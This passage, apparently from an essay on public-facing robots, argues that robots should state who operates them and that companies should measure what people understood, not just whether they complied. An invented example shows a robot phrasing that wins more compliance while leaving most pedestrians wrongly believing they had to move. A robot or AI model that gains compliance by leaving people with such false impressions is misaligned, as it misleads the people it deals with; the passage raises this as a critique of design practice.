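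The robot should also say who is responsible for it, aloud when something has gone wrong and in writing on its body the rest of the time. A designer can test this by asking people who have just encountered the robot to find out who operates it and make a complaint. If most of them can't do so within a few minutes, the phone number on the robot isn't enough.

Finally, companies should measure what people understood as well as whether they complied. Researchers could ask people afterwards whether they had to move, who would benefit if they did, and what the robot would have done if they had stayed. In an invented example, a company tries two lines on 100 pedestrians each. When the robot says "Excuse me, I need to get through", 85 step aside, but only 30 of the 100 know that they could have stayed. When it says "Could you let me pass, or shall I go round?", 70 step aside and 90 know that they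 had a choice. A company that counts only compliance will choose the first line, although most of the people who moved for it may have thought they had to.
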